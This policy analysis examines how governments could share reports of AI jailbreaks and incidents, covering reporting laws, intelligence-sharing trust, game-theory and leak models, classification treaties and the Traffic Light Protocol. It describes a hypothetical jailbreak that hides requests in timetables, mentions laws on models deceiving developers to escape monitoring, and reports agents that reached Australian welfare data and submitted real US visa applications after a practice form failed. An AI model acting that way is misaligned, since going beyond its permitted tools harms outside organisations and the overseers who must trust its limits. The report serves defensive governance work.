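The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, under the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Banking, health care and other industries have had similar centres for years. A bank that is attacked tells its centre, which can warn the other members without naming the bank. The plan set no opening date for the AI centre.

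The Treasury Department has a newer clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which appears to be the one that a 2026 cybersecurity executive order called for. Industry associations quoted by Federal News Network say it pairs companies and infrastructure operators with government agencies to find and patch vulnerabilities quickly. They also wrote that the administration considers it dependent on the 2015 Act, so a third lapse of the Act could disable much of Gold Eagle.

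That description fits software flaws, including those AI models discover, better than AI vulnerabilities, which a model's users usually cannot patch. Gold Eagle could still tell a bank to stop using Marlow 4 for some tasks. It is not clear from the associations' letter whether Gold Eagle handles such warnings.

### Reporting duties in Europe and the American states

Laws on AI incident reporting differ in how fast developers must act and whom they must tell.

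| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authority in the member state where the incident happened |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
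| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Article 73 covers systems for sensitive uses such as medical devices or hiring, and takes effect only when the Act's rules for those systems do. Article 55 is more relevant to a company like Marlow and took effect first, in August 2025. Its deadline is vague, but companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days of learning of a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

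Most of these duties begin when something has gone badly wrong. California's covers the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or suffers injury. It makes an exception for a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must report that even if nobody has been hurt. But none of the laws in the table would make Marlow report the student's jailbreak before anyone misused it. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does require makers of digital products to report some flaws, once attackers are exploiting them.)

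The EU has an explicit route for passing developers' reports to foreign governments. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests in the information they receive. It also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it is unclear whether either could receive a report this way.

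California exempts incident reports from its public records law and lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients. A report from a San Francisco developer would therefore normally reach the British government through the US federal government, if at all, unless the developer also told the British directly.

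Direct reporting from developers to governments can be slow. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, and to three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying the Guardian, reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only in mid-September. A 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to tell the government by early September at the latest. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the privacy consequences as minor. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider compulsory reporting with set deadlines, but such reporting is not yet law.

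### Whether US federal law requires reports

As of early December 2026, US federal law appears to contain no specific duty to report AI safety incidents, although the White House has said that disclosure is mandatory.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some general cybersecurity rules could also apply to an AI incident. Public companies must tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, and a 2022 law directs CISA to require critical infrastructure companies to report serious ones within 72 hours. These rules mainly concern harm to the reporting company's own systems. If a developer's agent gets into another organization's systems, the developer may not have to report anything.

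In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident in which its models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a department website.

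President Trump had just created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the Force responded by saying companies must disclose and remedy incidents as a national security obligation. The statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, and a task force cannot normally bind private companies by announcement. About a week later, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that none existed yet.

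The administration's other measures are voluntary too. On 29 September six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones announced after a meeting with the signatories on 3 December. The milestones cover auditors, internal controls and board committees, but include no deadline for reporting incidents.

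On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. Actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection or a backdoor count as instructed, so an official who collected only control incidents would miss many cases in which someone exploited an AI vulnerability.

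The Force may still close some of these gaps. It has put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, in charge of designing a process for companies to notify federal officials. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) includes jailbreaks among the events whose notification the Force will review. Covering jailbreaks would go further than any law in the table. The Force's recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, around 1 February 2027. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for Congress to build on state laws to create a single national safety regime, with CAISI testing the most advanced systems. This would also spare OpenAI from following different rules in each state.

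### Why a developer might keep quiet

Suppose Marlow's engineers have confirmed the timetable jailbreak and the law does not require them to report it. Telling the government could help protect the hospital abroad and the users of other companies' models.

But each official who receives the prompt could leak it, and a candid report could lead the government to restrict the model, as it reportedly did with Fable 5 in June. Reporting first has other disadvantages. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected by its agents, and he used the case to argue for compulsory reporting. That response was reasonable, but a rival that kept quiet about a similar problem would have avoided the attention.

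The Force seems to accept that fear of liability discourages reports. Shorouk News' Arabic-language article *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg account that officials at a White House meeting urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones. The account rests on one anonymous official. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief differently, as leniency towards companies when AI-driven attacks have overwhelmed their defences. That kind of relief would help the hospital if someone used Marlow 4 to attack it, but might not help Marlow. In both accounts the relief would be a recommendation to regulators, and the hospital's patients could still sue.

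Marlow's lawyers also could not rule out that a report sent to the Super Intelligence Force would reach prosecutors. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is also the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

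One remedy is to send reports to an agency that does not punish anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, treats whether reports go to a regulator as an important design choice. American pilots, for example, can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. CISA or CAISI could collect reports about AI in a similar way, but developers would have to trust the agency not to share their reports more widely than promised.

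Without that assurance, Marlow might send its home government only a sanitised version and forbid officials to pass even that on.

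## Trust between governments and how many partners to tell

Suppose Marlow relents and lets its home government tell foreign partners about the timetable jailbreak. Officials then have to choose which partners to tell. They cannot take the prompt back after sending it, and they may never learn what a recipient did with it.

Trust here means having good reason to expect that a partner will protect the information, use it only as agreed, report honestly and share its own findings in return. That reason can be the partner's past conduct, a formal agreement on handling secrets or a shared interest.

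### Meeting one condition and failing another

A partner with good intentions may be unable to keep a secret. *The Social Ties that Bind* (Tuinier, Zaalberg and Rietjens, 2022) gives the example of the United Nations mission in Mali, where the UN's reputation for poor information security discouraged partners from sharing.

A government that can protect a partner's secrets may still choose to disclose them. In 2017 the Trump administration disclosed highly classified intelligence gathered by Israel to Russian officials in the Oval Office. An opinion article in Washington Monthly (2025) argues that this shook allies' confidence. American agencies can guard files well, but their physical security and vetting do not stop a president from disclosing the contents.

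Even reliable partners can pass on bad intelligence. Tuinier and colleagues give the example of a fabricated account of an Iraqi biological weapons programme, which came from a single source and reached American decision-makers through German services between 2000 and 2002. To report honestly to one another, governments therefore have to say how sure they are and why.

In 2013 it emerged that Britain's GCHQ had broken into the systems of the Belgian telecommunications company Belgacom, reportedly without telling the Belgian intelligence services. Belgium's oversight committee concluded that it was no longer clear which services counted as friendly. Belgium's General Intelligence and Security Service replied that isolation would be the wrong response and that cooperation had to continue. Both positions make sense, because Belgium could still want GCHQ's warnings about other countries' hackers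 while hesitating to send GCHQ a list of flaws in Belgian networks.

Officials therefore do better to ask which condition matters most for a particular report. For the timetable jailbreak, protection matters most because anyone who gets the prompt can use it. Honesty matters more when a partner reports on a model made by its own national champion.

### How partners cheat, and why it is hard to notice

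*Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (Walsh, 2007) is the standard political science account of how governments can cheat when they share intelligence. A government that sends intelligence can alter or invent it, withhold it, or exaggerate how good its sources are. A government that receives intelligence can pass it to a third country deliberately, or lose it to a spy. In either case, the other government often cannot tell. Agencies hide their sources even from other agencies of the same government, so recipients struggle to check what they receive. A government that publicly accused its partner of cheating would have to reveal what the two had been sharing, so it is hard to damage a cheat's reputation.

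Reports of AI flaws are in one respect easier to check than ordinary intelligence, because a recipient can run the jailbreak on Marlow 4 and see whether it works. Partners therefore have little reason to invent one. They can still withhold flaws as easily as before, because an institute that hears nothing cannot tell whether its partner found nothing. Leaks may be harder to trace than in ordinary intelligence work, since several people can discover the same jailbreak. If the timetable trick appears on a forum a month after officials sent it to three allies, one of the allies may have leaked it, or someone else may have discovered it independently.

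Governments can reduce these risks by sharing only where their interests match and by spelling out what each side will provide. Walsh argues that if this is not enough, they often build some hierarchy into the arrangement. The stronger state supervises the weaker one and provides money, protection or intelligence in exchange.

His main examples come from the early Cold War. The United States wanted West German intelligence on Soviet forces, but feared that the Gehlen Organization, the German service that collected it, employed Soviet agents and former Nazis vulnerable to blackmail. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) therefore attached staff to each of the organization's departments, received all its reports, financed much of its work and insisted on learning the names of its personnel. Britain faced much lighter controls because its foreign policy was closer to that of the United States.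 The two countries agreed on common security procedures and training, and apparently on limits to how widely each government could circulate shared material.

AI institutes could use a mild version of this. The home government might let a foreign tester try the jailbreak on the home government's computers, in its building, but not let the tester take a copy.

Tuinier and colleagues doubt that control explains most cooperation, and give more weight to reputation, shared professional standards and a sense of common identity. Supervision is expensive and never complete. For example, the Dutch domestic security service took CIA money in the early Cold War and still flatly refused some of the CIA's requests. Webb (2010), reviewing Walsh's later book *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* for a CIA journal, accepts that trust may matter more between officers in the field, but thinks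 shared interests matter more between nations. Webb also points out that a powerful state can end up dependent on a weak one that holds information nobody else can supply.

The Anglo-American case cannot settle this argument, because the two countries had common interests, common procedures and wartime friendships all at once. AI institutes offer even less evidence, because the oldest date from 2023 and have had little time to earn or lose a reputation.

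### How incident response teams build trust

Computer incident response teams are more open than intelligence services, and more of their experience is on record. Ferette (2014) informally examined four groups for the EU's cybersecurity agency in *Scalable and Accepted Methods for Trust Building in Operational Communities*. Trust grew gradually, as people came to trust other people, then other teams, and finally teams came to trust each other. Teams earned trust by being skilled, stable and quick to act on what they received.

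FIRST, a worldwide forum of response teams founded in 1990, admits a new team only if two existing members sponsor it, and one of them usually visits it. But FIRST's general mailing list carries almost no sensitive information, because members do not know who else is reading. Members build most of their trust in small workshops. TF-CSIRT, a similar forum, makes full members renew their details every four months and keeps its most sensitive discussions for closed meetings. A European group for banks is stricter. Its participants sign a non-disclosure agreement before every meeting, send the same people each time if they can, and do not tolerate a member who is always silent.

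Another of the groups, NSP-Security, requires members to act on what they learn and forbids them to repost it. Ferette points out that these rules can conflict, since acting may mean notifying someone else. Foreign officials who received the timetable jailbreak on similar terms would face the same conflict over whether to notify the hospital.

Anonymous sharing still requires trust. Jisc, which runs Britain's academic computer network, summarises a conference talk by Alexandre Sieira on this problem. Anonymity protects a victim who reports an attack, but recipients then have to act on a report from a source they cannot judge. This matters less for a complete jailbreak, which recipients can test. The problem would be worst for a sanitised version, because recipients could not test the jailbreak or judge who reported it.

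AI institutes may be able to use relationships that response teams already have. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that UN expert groups have repeatedly recognised the role of national teams in international cooperation. Cooperation between teams takes more than goodwill, though. When the Software Engineering Institute (2012) asked response teams from seven European countries to cooperate on a task, their success depended on how prepared and organised they were and whether they followed good practice.

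### When repeated sharing pays

Game theory has a simple explanation for why a government would send useful reports when it could just receive them. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) describes the basic model. In each round, two players decide independently whether to help each other. A player who helps loses c and gives the other a larger benefit, b.

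Suppose two governments each decide whether to help the other by sending a useful report. The receiver gains b, and the sender loses c, which includes staff time, the risk of a leak and the irritation of the developer concerned. Let b be 10 and c be 4. If both governments share, each gains 6. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one shares, it loses 4 and the other gains 10. In a single round, each government does better by withholding, whatever the other does.

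Repeated rounds of sharing change this because a government can respond to what its partner did in earlier rounds. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. It is low if officials are impatient or expect the relationship to end soon. Suppose each government shares until the other fails to, then stops for good.

1. A government that keeps sharing gains b − c every round. Counting later rounds at their reduced weight, this adds up to (b − c)/(1 − δ).
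2. A government that withholds now gains b once and nothing afterwards.
3. Sharing is at least as good if (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

With the numbers above, δ must be at least 0.4 for sharing to continue. At 0.5, continued sharing is worth 12, against 10 for withholding. At 0.3, it is worth only about 8.6, so the exchange breaks down. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) derives essentially the same threshold and calls it the classical condition for direct reciprocity.

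Even when δ is high enough to make sharing possible, two governments may still not share. If each expects nothing from the other, neither gains by starting alone.

The model also assumes that each side can see whether the other shared, which is doubtful for AI flaws. If a government notices a withheld report only with probability q, the condition becomes δ ≥ c/(c + q(b − c)). If governments notice one withheld report in four, the required δ rises from 0.4 to about 0.73. Joint testing would help because each side's staff could see what the other's had found.

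Stopping for good after one lapse is also harsh, since the partner may have missed a report by accident. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* includes a more generous strategy that sometimes cooperates even after the partner has not. In a large population, cooperation survives if the chance of forgiving a lapse stays below 1 − c/(δb). In the running example, where δ is 0.8, a government could overlook just under half of its partner's lapses. Tuinier and colleagues likewise think "somewhat forgiving" partners cooperate better.

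### When one side has little to offer

Many leading AI developers are American, so the US government will probably hear of more flaws than, say, the Canadian government. Each government has to compare what it loses by sharing with what it gains from the other's reports. Suppose the United States loses 4 by sharing a report and Canada gains 10 from it, while Canada loses 1 by sharing a report and the United States gains 5 from it. Canada will keep sharing if its δ is at least 0.1, but the United States needs a δ of at least 0.8.

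If Canadian reports are worth only 3 to the United States, no amount of patience makes sharing worthwhile, because the Americans give up 4 each round to get 3 back. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) makes a similar point about equal players. When the helper loses as much as the other player gains, no strategy can make cooperation the best reply, however many past rounds it takes into account.

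The weaker side can offer a different kind of help in return. After the Second World War, according to Walsh, Britain kept sending the United States intelligence partly in the hope of American help with atomic weapons. A country with few AI developers could offer logs from attacks on its own hospitals, analysts who read the attackers' language, or skilled testers; Britain has offered skilled testers. Thurnherr notes that much of what AISI could share, such as research methods and standards, is its own work and does not come from companies.

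The stronger side may also gain directly from protecting its partner. If criminals use the timetable jailbreak against a Canadian hospital, they may attack an American one next, and Marlow loses customers in both countries. Call this gain s. The American condition becomes δ ≥ (c − s)/b. With c at 4, b at 3 and s at 3, the required weight falls from an impossible 1.33 to 0.33. If s is larger than c, the United States should send the warning even if it gets nothing in return. This could apply to rivals as well as allies.

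Experiments with unequal players give some support to the worry about weaker partners. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, both weak and strong players cooperated most when their partner was strong. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, found that inequality could raise a group's total payoff when returns grew in proportion to contributions, but lowered it when the group had to reach a threshold. Pooling reports of attacks looks more like the proportional case, while blocking a jailbreak on every affected model before it becomes public looks more like the threshold case. However, people in economics experiments are only a loose guide to how governments behave.

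### The chance of a leak

Each additional partner told a secret could leak it. If each partner leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n partners keep the secret is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses an invented value of 2% for p.

| Partners told | Example | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One close ally | 2.0% |
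| 4 | The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance | 7.8% |
| 9 | The other members of the ten-member network of AI institutes | 16.6% |

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a related model, with parameters taken from known scandals, to estimate how long conspiracies could stay secret. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* applies the formula above to the number of conspirators in each unit of time. Both models count people, while the table counts governments, and both account for how long the secret has been kept.

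Counting people instead of governments can change which circle looks safer. If each official has a 0.1% chance of leaking, a government that tells 20 officials has the 2% risk in the table. Nine such governments have a combined risk of 16.5%, which is less than the 18% risk from a single government that tells 200 officials.

How long the jailbreak must stay secret matters as much as how many partners know about it. If each partner has a 2% chance of leaking it each year, the chance that at least one of nine partners leaks it within three years is 42%. When a flaw has no complete fix, telling only a few partners may only delay the leak.

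### Why telling one partner can mean telling all of them

The rising percentages are not a reason for officials to stop at a few partners, at least if the partners are identical and the benefits simply add up.

Suppose each partner brings a benefit g and leaks independently with probability p, and the total harm from leaks is L however many partners leak. Telling the first partner is worthwhile if g is larger than pL. A later partner's leak does extra harm only if all the earlier partners have kept the secret, so the nth partner adds an expected loss of pL(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This loss shrinks as n grows while the benefit stays the same, so if telling the first partner is worthwhile, each further partner adds a larger net benefit than the one before.

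For example, if L is 100, p is 2% and g is 2.1, the first partner adds a gain of 2.1 and an expected loss of 2, for a net gain of 0.1. The ninth adds the same gain but an expected loss of only about 1.7. Telling all nine gives a total net gain of about 2.3. If g is 1.9 instead, telling one partner gives a net loss of 0.1, but telling all nine gives a net gain of about 0.5.

Officials who would tell four allies but not nine therefore need a further reason, either that the fifth partner differs from the first four or that one of the assumptions is wrong.

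The assumption that partners are identical is the easiest to reject. In the example, a partner with a 10% chance of leaking would add an expected loss of 10 if told first, and would have to bring nearly five times the usual benefit. Benefits also differ, since the report is more useful to a country whose hospitals run Marlow 4 than to one where nobody has bought it.

The benefit of telling more partners depends on why the government is sharing. If it wants to warn people, the benefits roughly add up, since each country protects its own hospitals. If it wants help confirming the flaw, a second tester is useful, but by the ninth, testers mostly repeat earlier work. Suppose the first partner adds 5 units of benefit, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. If the added risk of a leak from each partner outweighs 1.25 units but not 2.5, the government should stop at two, even if all the partners are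 equally safe.

Leaks may not be independent either. American officials kept sharing secrets with the British government after learning, early in the Cold War, that Soviet spies had penetrated it. One reason Walsh gives is that they thought the Soviet Union had penetrated the United States to a similar degree. The Soviets could already get some of the same secrets from the United States, so sharing them with Britain added only a modest risk. A partner with the same weaknesses as the sender adds less risk than the formula implies.

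The best general argument for telling few partners is that each member of a larger group might be more careless. Tuinier and colleagues warn that as a group grows, it becomes harder to see who is contributing, and free-riding and unauthorised use become more tempting. *Intelligence sharing practices in international organizations* finds that NATO members share less than the alliance's official ambitions imply, and mentions a lack of trust in NATO. The silence on FIRST's mailing list also fits this pattern. If the risk per partner doubles to 4% when nine governments know, the chance of a leak becomes 31%. With g at 2.1, telling all nine then produces a net loss of about 12.

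The harm from a leak also varies. If attackers have an even chance of finding the jailbreak themselves before anyone fixes it, a leak does roughly half as much harm. It does more harm if several hostile states obtain the jailbreak separately. No government has published leak rates for AI flaws, so these calculations can show which facts matter but not how many partners to tell.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

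In her 2025 framework, Thurnherr sorts information to decide what the British and American institutes should tell the international network of institutes. She starts with information that would foster consensus, build trust or help other institutes develop their skills. She then asks whether the information is potentially sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security.

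If both answers are no, the information is a "no brainer" and the institutes should share it by default. If either answer is yes, the information is "high trust", and the institutes should keep it from the network for now but might share it with a particular ally. If the answers are less clear, the information falls into a "gray area" and the institutes should decide case by case.

| Tier | Thurnherr's examples |
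|---|---|
| No brainers | Definitions of AI incidents, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, lessons on running an institute |
| Gray area | Detailed test methods, risk estimates, early research, test results once a model is on the market |
| High trust | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

She does not classify reports of individual AI flaws. Three invented reports show where her questions would put them.

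| Report | Sensitive or proprietary? | Dangerous if leaked? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that some models mishandle requests in tabular form | No | Unclear, since it hints at where to look | Gray area |
| The full timetable jailbreak, before Marlow has a fix | Unclear, since an outsider found it but set conditions | Yes | High trust |
| A prompt injection flaw in the unreleased Marlow 5, found under a testing agreement | Yes | Unclear | High trust |

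Even the sanitised warning falls in the gray area. That classification seems too cautious if a developer can act on the warning, but about right if the warning only points attackers towards tables.

A bigger problem is that the framework considers whether sharing would do some good, but not how much or how soon. The two "high trust" reports differ in this respect. Nobody abroad uses Marlow 5 yet, so withholding its flaw does other countries very little harm. But Marlow 4 is already running in the foreign hospital, which stays exposed each week that nobody warns it. Officials would have to judge the size and urgency of the benefit themselves, and reassess them as things change. For example, the report on the timetable trick could drop to a lower tier once every affected developer has blocked it.

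Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad and that her answers will become outdated. For instance, the institutes might gain legal powers over companies and would then depend less on the companies' goodwill. Their testing is voluntary for now, so her concern about losing companies' trust still applies. She also mentions risks that the framework leaves out. For example, institutes that share everything may all adopt the same methods and miss the same flaws.

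The framework also treats the network as a single recipient. It allows for sharing "high trust" information with specific allies but gives no method for choosing them, although the choice depends mostly on how partners differ. The four conditions of trust could partly supply a method. An institute might send the full jailbreak only to governments with a good record of protecting secrets, and seek second opinions on a domestic developer's model from governments with a record of candour.

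The "no brainers" can help an institute learn which governments those are. Exchanging test standards and incident definitions is a low-stakes early round of the repeated game, and it shows whether a partner replies, admits mistakes and contributes work of its own. But it reveals almost nothing about whether a partner can protect a secret, because nobody has much reason to steal this kind of information.

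The government of the country with the hospital may be the hardest case. Suppose it is the only government that can reach the hospital quickly, but its security is poor, so it fails the condition that matters most for receiving a working jailbreak. Marlow's home government could withhold the prompt and send only the mitigation, which is to turn timetables back into plain sentences before the safety check. The hospital could act on that the same day, but anyone else who read the instruction could guess that the jailbreak used timetables.

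## Rules for handling shared information

Anything the home government sends to the hospital's country will carry conditions on who may read it, where they may keep it and whom they may tell. Some conditions come from treaties, and others from labels that senders and recipients have agreed to respect. Governments and response teams designed most of them for military secrets and software flaws, so they don't fully suit jailbreaks. Suppose, for example, that Marlow is British and the hospital is in Lisbon.

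### Agreements between states

A security-of-information agreement is a treaty in which two governments promise to protect each other's classified information. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Information* (2025) is Britain's treaty with Portugal. The two countries signed it in September 2025, but it had not entered into force when Britain published it that December. The example assumes that it is now in force.

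The treaty matches the two countries' classification levels so that Portuguese officials know how to treat a British marking. Each country must protect the other's information as well as it protects its own at the matching level. The last column of the table comes from the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020), a guide that Britain may have revised since. A clearance is a government's decision that someone may see information up to a certain level.

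| British marking | Portuguese marking | Who may read it | How Britain stores a partner's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | RESERVADO | People who need it, after recruitment checks | Locked office furniture |
| None; Britain treats it as UK SECRET | CONFIDENCIAL | People who need it and hold a clearance | An approved security container, or an open storage area with extra controls |
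| UK SECRET | SECRETO | As above | As above |
| UK TOP SECRET | MUITO SECRETO | People who need it and hold a higher clearance | A container approved for top secret material, an open storage area with extra controls, or an alarmed vault |

The marking largely determines who can work on the jailbreak. If AISI marks its report UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, Portuguese testers need only the ordinary checks on identity, nationality, employment and criminal record. AISI could even email the report unencrypted if the two sides had no suitable system, although this would be unsafe for a working jailbreak. If AISI marks the report UK SECRET, every tester needs security clearance, and a private firm that helps them needs clearance for its premises too. A British official must normally apply 20 working days ahead to discuss the report at that firm's office, nearly a third of the student's 90 days.

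The treaty covers only information that a government has classified for national security reasons. If Marlow emails the jailbreak to AISI and AISI forwards it to Lisbon unmarked, the treaty does not apply. Information marked simply OFFICIAL gets little more protection. According to the British guide, foreign partners treat it as unclassified, although Britain expects them not to publish it or pass it on without consent.

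These treaties do not oblige anyone to share information. The Portuguese one expressly excludes any such obligation, and a US regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile describes American agreements in the same way. Some partner governments want their agreements with the United States kept confidential, so outsiders cannot compile a full list. In March 2020, Britain's guide listed general agreements with eight countries, including France, Germany and Japan. The Ministry of Defence negotiates separate arrangements for defence information.

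British officials must also satisfy their own government's rules before they send classified material abroad. The guide requires a business need, a recipient who needs to know, the originator's consent, a partner that is able and willing to protect the material, and agreed security arrangements. None of these conditions concerns what will happen to the partner if Britain does not share the material. But the guide also tells officials to base their decisions on risk, so they can consider the danger to the hospital.

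If a recipient loses the jailbreak, the sender needs to know quickly. Under the Portuguese treaty, the recipient must investigate a suspected breach immediately, but it doesn't have to alert the sender until it has confirmed the breach and judged that the information is lost or compromised. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement concerning security procedures for exchanging and protecting classified information* (2021), which covers exchanges between the EU and Britain, requires immediate notice even of suspected losses. This stricter rule suits jailbreaks better, because Marlow could tighten its filter while investigators were still checking whether anyone had copied the prompt.

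### Originator control, need-to-know and release markings

Besides protecting a report, a partner may have to limit how it uses and shares it. Under the treaty, Portugal may use British information only for the purpose for which Britain provided it. Portugal may not lower the information's classification, disclose it to a third party or publish it without Britain's prior written approval. Within the Portuguese government, the need-to-know rule allows people with a clearance to read the report only if they need it for their official duties.

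Portuguese officials may pass the report to other parts of their government that need it and can protect it. A state hospital might count as one of these, but a private hospital would be a third party, so Portugal would need Britain's approval to warn it. The DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs American arms sales, has a stricter model clause in its *Sample Text for a Program-Specific Security Agreement*. The clause also forbids release to any firm that a third country's company owns or controls, unless the sender agrees. Under that wording, officials could not warn a Lisbon hospital owned by a Spanish chain until the sender agreed.

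The EU–UK agreement also restricts sharing inside the EU. It names six EU bodies, including the Commission and therefore its AI Office. These bodies need Britain's written consent to share a British report with any other EU body, such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Senders show some of these limits by marking the document. The treaty's "UK/PRT EYES ONLY" marking, which exists only for levels above UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, restricts a report to people who hold British nationality, Portuguese nationality or both, and no other. A tester with British and Canadian nationality could not read it. American documents use NOFORN for information that no foreign national may see, and REL TO, followed by a list of countries, for information that those countries may have. At an AI institute that recruits internationally, such a marking could exclude the person best able to test the flaw.

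Under the treaty, the originator is the government that provides the information. The treaty gives the student and Marlow no rights. Their conditions bind officials in Lisbon only if AISI copies them into its own terms, which the treaty allows.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Response teams mostly exchange unclassified information, and they use the Traffic Light Protocol to handle it. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines version 2.0, which CISA adopted in November 2022. This version has four labels, one of which has a stricter form.

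| Label | Who may have the information | What Portugal's national response team could do with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only; at a meeting, only those present | The named analysts could study it but not tell their colleagues |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Colleagues could test it, but nobody could warn the hospital |
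| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know | The team could warn the hospital |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | The team could tell other response teams |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The team could publish it |

TLP:AMBER lets some recipients share more widely than others, because recipients can pass information to their clients, meaning those who receive cybersecurity services from them. A national response team's clients include everyone it serves, but a foreign AI institute may provide no such services and so have no clients to warn. If AISI wants the hospital to hear about the jailbreak, it may do better to send an AMBER report to Portugal's response team than to Portugal's AI testers. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a community, which means people in cybersecurity and defence unless the sender defines it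 otherwise. This could exclude many AI researchers.

TLP labels only set how widely information may be shared. They do not cover encryption or storage, and FIRST does not intend them to affect freedom of information laws. FIRST describes TLP as "not a formal classification scheme", and INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says the protocol does not apply to classified information. A government classification comes with clearances, storage rules and encryption standards, and breaking the rules can be a crime. In Britain, for example, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence to disclose another state's confidential information if the disclosure is damaging.

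TLP therefore works by agreement. The sender must make sure recipients understand the labels, and may add further restrictions. A recipient who wants to share more widely must get the sender's explicit permission, which is a voluntary form of originator control. Someone who ignores a label may break a contract or stop receiving reports, but the label itself does not make sharing a crime. The advantage is that a hospital technician without a security clearance can receive an AMBER report within minutes.

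### STIX, TAXII and MISP

Response teams handle more reports than their staff can read, so their computers also exchange reports automatically. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for writing threat intelligence so that software can process it. A STIX file can describe an attacker, a method, a flaw and the clues that reveal an attack, and how these are connected. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for moving such files. One computer holds collections of reports, and other computers with permission can download reports or add new ones. MISP is an open-source platform on which analysts store reports, look for clues that appear in several of them, and copy selected reports to other organisations' MISP servers.

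These tools can handle a report on a jailbreak, but not very well. STIX 2.1, the current version, describes a vulnerability as a weakness in software or hardware that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A prompt injection that steals files fits this description. The timetable jailbreak fits it poorly, for the same reason it fits poorly under the US law on sharing cyber threat indicators, which also refers to confidentiality, integrity and availability. An analyst could instead file the jailbreak as an "attack pattern", STIX's category for attackers' methods, and explain it in free text.

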